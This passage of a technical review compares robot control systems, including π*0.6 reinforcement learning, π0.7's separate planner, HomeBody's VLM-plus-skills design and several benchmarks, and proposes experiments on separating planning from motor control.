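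The kitchen figures combine 20 trials with changed object positions, 20 with changed lighting and 20 with distractions. The gain is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from Long-VLA's object detector, which the base policy lacks.

Small improvements per step can produce gains of this size. If all ten steps were equally hard, raising the success rate per step from about 92.3% to 94.4% would account for the rise from 45% to 56%. CALVIN supplies the instruction for each subtask, so the simulated results show that one model can handle handoffs better, but they don't test whether it can work out the steps itself. The 2025 BEHAVIOR winner tracked its stage within a single network to help it work out the steps.

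### Thirteen hours of espresso

Some of the best evidence that a single policy can be reliable comes from robots that repeat one job. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve π0.6 at particular tasks. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and a third assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

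The method starts with the robot attempting a task many times, sometimes with a person stepping in to correct it. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network then learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish, and failed attempts count as very long ones. Over a stretch of N steps, the advantage of what the robot did is

A = (steps left before) − (steps left after) − N

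Suppose the network predicts that making an espresso will take 600 more steps. If it predicts 500 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is 600 − 500 − 50 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot instead drops the coffee holder during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 900, the advantage is 600 − 900 − 50 = −350.

The team labels each recorded action as good or bad, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and always labels human corrections as good. The policy receives this label as an extra input and learns from both kinds of action. When controlling the robot, it always receives the "good" label, so it produces the kind of movements that went well.

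On the hardest tasks, learning from these attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. π0.6 also writes its own subtasks, but the good-or-bad label enters the model after the subtask, so the label affects only the movements. The gains are therefore mainly evidence of better motor control.

They are also weaker evidence about long tasks than the 13 hours might suggest. Amin and colleagues count an espresso as a success only if the robot finishes within 200 seconds. At that pace, 13 hours is enough for 234 drinks. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time would make about 211 of them, and its chance of making all 234 would be about one in 50 billion. A café owner might be happy with 211 drinks, but a single task with 234 dependent steps would need every step to succeed.

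Repeating a task also depends less on memory. The café robot doesn't need a record of the previous drink if it has cleared the machine and put the tools back. It also practices the same steps in the same order hundreds of times, whereas a household robot may never face quite the same mess twice.

Laundry is partly an exception. A company that folds clothes in laundromats and homes, quoted by Physical Intelligence, calls folding a long-horizon task because a slightly misplaced corner can spoil the final fold. That is a fair description of folding a single shirt, where each fold depends on the one before, but the sequence starts again with the next shirt.

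Doing the same task repeatedly is still valuable, since much paid work is repetitive. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced a faster reinforcement learning method in *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL*. The company says the method improves throughput on precise tasks with a few hours of data. A planner would add little to repetitive jobs if the order of steps never changes.

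### π0.7 brings the planner back

π∗0.6 needed separate training for each job. π0.7 is an attempt to put the same skills into one general model. Ai and colleagues trained it on recordings from the π∗0.6 specialists, along with human demonstrations, failed attempts and videos of people. The training prompts include how long each recording took, how good it was on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt asks for a fast run with a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

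Without further training, π0.7 roughly matched the specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It completed more tasks per hour than the specialists on the harder laundry test and on box building. Versions trained without the quality labels, or without recordings of earlier models' attempts, did worse. Physical Intelligence describes the results as "initial signs" of a general capability, which seems about right.

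π0.7 can also carry out a job with several stages, such as replacing the bag in a kitchen trash can, from one broad instruction. Ai and colleagues report that task by progress, with up to 12 points for steps such as lifting out the old bag and closing the cabinet, so the score doesn't show how often the robot finished the whole job.

Physical Intelligence presents π0.7 as a single model, but the complete system can use three. A high-level policy, with the same design but trained separately, generates the subtasks. An image generator with 14 billion parameters produces pictures of how the scene should look after each subtask. π0.7 takes the goal, the subtask and, if available, these pictures, and produces the robot's movements.

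The system is effectively layered, with three models running in parallel at different speeds. The image generator takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end GPUs, and it starts a new set of pictures when the subtask changes or after four seconds. π0.7 takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to predict a chunk, using the most recent subtask and pictures.

Because the motor policy receives the overall goal as well as the subtask, it could learn to ignore the subtask. Ai and colleagues tested whether it would follow instructions that contradicted its training data. In the data, trash went in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin, and they told the robot to do the reverse. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. When the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, after training only on moving it from a fridge to a microwave, the generated pictures were critical for success. The policy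 is less likely to repeat its trained behavior when given a picture of the plate inside the fridge than when given only a sentence.

In the most useful experiment, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on tasks for which they had collected no robot data, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer or toasting a bagel. These tasks take up to five minutes, and the researchers say that asking only for the finished result would not work. But the robot could do them when a person gave π0.7 one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained a high-level policy on those instructions. On five tasks, the robot performed roughly as well with this policy as with a human coach, and nobody had to record any new movements.

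π0.7 evidently had most of the movements it needed, but not the sequence. CoachSI's team trained a similar lesson back into the policy and removed the coach, while Ai and colleagues put it in a separate planner. Either approach may work, but the separate planner has a practical advantage, since learning a new chore can't damage the motor policy's old skills.

Success rates are often above 90% on familiar tasks, but range from 60% to 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new kind of robot. At those rates, a robot given two independent new tasks would complete both 36% to 64% of the time. Ai and colleagues also admit that it's hard to know which tasks are really new to a model with so much training data. Similar kitchen appliances appeared in its human videos and in outside datasets.

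No 2026 demonstration of a single model on long, varied chores comes with a trial record as extensive as the BEHAVIOR Challenge's.

### A planner with no VLA

If a VLM can choose the steps, a robot may not need a VLA to carry them out. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) tested this with GPT-6 Astra and a Unitree G1 humanoid. The VLM calls skills from a library, such as walking to a place, picking up an object, putting one down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it. Each skill takes a target, carries out the movement and returns the result.

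The robot starts by exploring the kitchen. Astra chooses where the robot should go, and the robot records video, depth measurements and its own position. Astra then uses these recordings to build a 3D copy of the room in a simulator. The copy gives Astra a spatial memory, so it can plan a trip to a drawer that is no longer in view.

In one demonstration, a person asks the robot to gather the coffee bags and throw away the milk and juice cartons that have gone bad, which takes repeated trips across the room. In the other, someone has forgotten their medicine. The robot uses its stored images to find the correct drawer, opens it with its right hand, gives the person the medicine, and throws out a carton with its left hand.

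The team needed no training data from that kitchen and trained no new policy. They can also replace the VLM when a better one comes out. Two demonstrations in one kitchen show that the approach can work, but they are too few to show how often it does. The robot may also be slow, since the video of it taking an object from a drawer is sped up 4 to 14 times.

HomeBody removes the VLA, but engineers have divided the job of a motor policy among separate skills rather than leaving it all to the VLM. A humanoid rarely stops exactly where a planned route ends, so it has to adjust its position before it reaches for anything. The drawer skill uses camera images to line the robot up with the handle. The robot then hooks the handle and walks backward. The skills can also retry a movement without waiting for Astra.

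However, the robot can do only what its skills allow. In the counter task, it could pick up the soup and put it in an open cupboard, but to scrub a plate it would need a new skill that someone would have to build. A VLA would need demonstrations of scrubbing too, but a single model could learn scrubbing along with many other movements, and might adapt it to a pan. HomeBody's approach therefore seems best suited to chores that consist mostly of fetching, carrying and opening things.

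### General-purpose models at the controls

Other researchers have tested how well language models with no specialized robot training can control robots. The results depend heavily on what the model is allowed to command.

*Butter-Bench* (2025) has a language model control a robot that drives around an office, using fairly simple commands. According to *LLM robots can't pass butter*, a post by the same team at Andon Labs, the model chooses actions such as "go forward", "rotate" and "navigate to coordinate". The team says their robot can solve math problems that nobody in the office can, but when they ask it to clean, it keeps driving off the stairs. Avoiding stairs doesn't take dexterity, so this looks like a failure to judge the surroundings, and a VLA for arm movements would not obviously have helped.

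Newer models do better. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results from Embody, its suite of tests with different robot bodies and levels of control. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest score, 0.389, and the older Claude Opus 4 had the lowest, 0.115. These scores are normalized averages, not task completion rates. On a good run, a chat model with no robotics training could write and download its own tools to walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze or move a plate from a counter to a stove. Anthropic also found that the robot's body and control interface affected the score as much as the choice of model.

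That finding makes it hard to say how good a general-purpose model is at controlling robots. A model that only has to call a skill such as "pick up the plate" is doing a planner's job, while one that chooses every joint angle is also doing the motor policy's job. A high score on the first task is weak evidence that a model can do the second.

*RoboDojo* (2026) makes comparisons between systems more standardized. It tests skills such as folding, pouring and hammering in simulation and on real robots. The real-robot tests all use the same hardware, lighting and procedure for resetting the scene, and teams can submit their policies for remote testing.

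According to *“小脑”走上舞台中央* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance site, the RoboDojo team has tested GPT-6 this way. The model generalized to new situations far better than other systems but was much weaker at precise movements and long tasks. The testers stopped the real-robot trial partway through because GPT-6 kept producing unsafe actions, which damaged the equipment. They called the problem a "physical commonsense gap".

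The article is a secondhand account with no scores, and it promotes Huayan Robotics, which sells a "cerebellum" for robots. It concludes that the missing part is a reliable motor controller. Such a controller would help with precision, and one with force limits could block some dangerous movements. But if the model lacks physical common sense, it will also choose bad actions within those limits, such as stacking a heavy pan on a glass, and a better controller would still carry them out.

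### Which separation matters?

The systems that choose their own steps can be compared by what does each job and how often it runs:

| System | What chooses the step | What produces the movement | Difference in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | The VLA itself, in words | The same VLA | It writes subtasks less often than it predicts movements |
| π0.7 | A separate policy of the same design, in words | The VLA, sometimes with generated pictures | Subtasks and pictures update more slowly than movements |
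| HomeBody | GPT-6 Astra, through tool calls | A library of skills | Astra chooses a skill, which then runs on its own |

Using two separate models has the weakest support. π0.5 did best when it chose its own subtasks, and adding a second model for part of the movement made Fan and colleagues' robot worse at completing five subtasks in a row. π0.7 uses a separate planner, but Ai and colleagues don't compare it with a version that uses one set of weights for both jobs. Separate models are easier to replace and retrain, which is a good reason to use them even if they don't make the robot more reliable.

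The case for giving a policy explicit subtasks is stronger when the task is new. Training on subtask labels gave π0.5 much of the benefit on familiar chores, but π0.7 needed someone or something to supply the steps for new ones. This makes sense because a policy can learn the usual order of steps in a familiar chore from demonstrations, and it has no demonstrations of a new chore.

All three systems have parts that run at different speeds, which would be hard to avoid with today's large models. One GPT-6 Astra system took 18.3 seconds per call on RoboMME. At that rate, a robot that accepts 50 commands a second would need 915 commands to keep moving until the next answer. The model could produce them all in advance, but the robot would then move for 18 seconds without reacting to anything. Otherwise, a faster component has to take over, whether it is a VLA, a skill or a program that the model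 wrote itself. A system can run at two speeds without putting subtasks into words, as Figure's original Helix did.

None of these studies varies all three factors separately. A good experiment would train a single model and a pair of models of the same total size on the same data, then run each with and without written subtasks. It would also vary how often the system chooses a new subtask and include both familiar and unfamiliar chores with at least eight steps.
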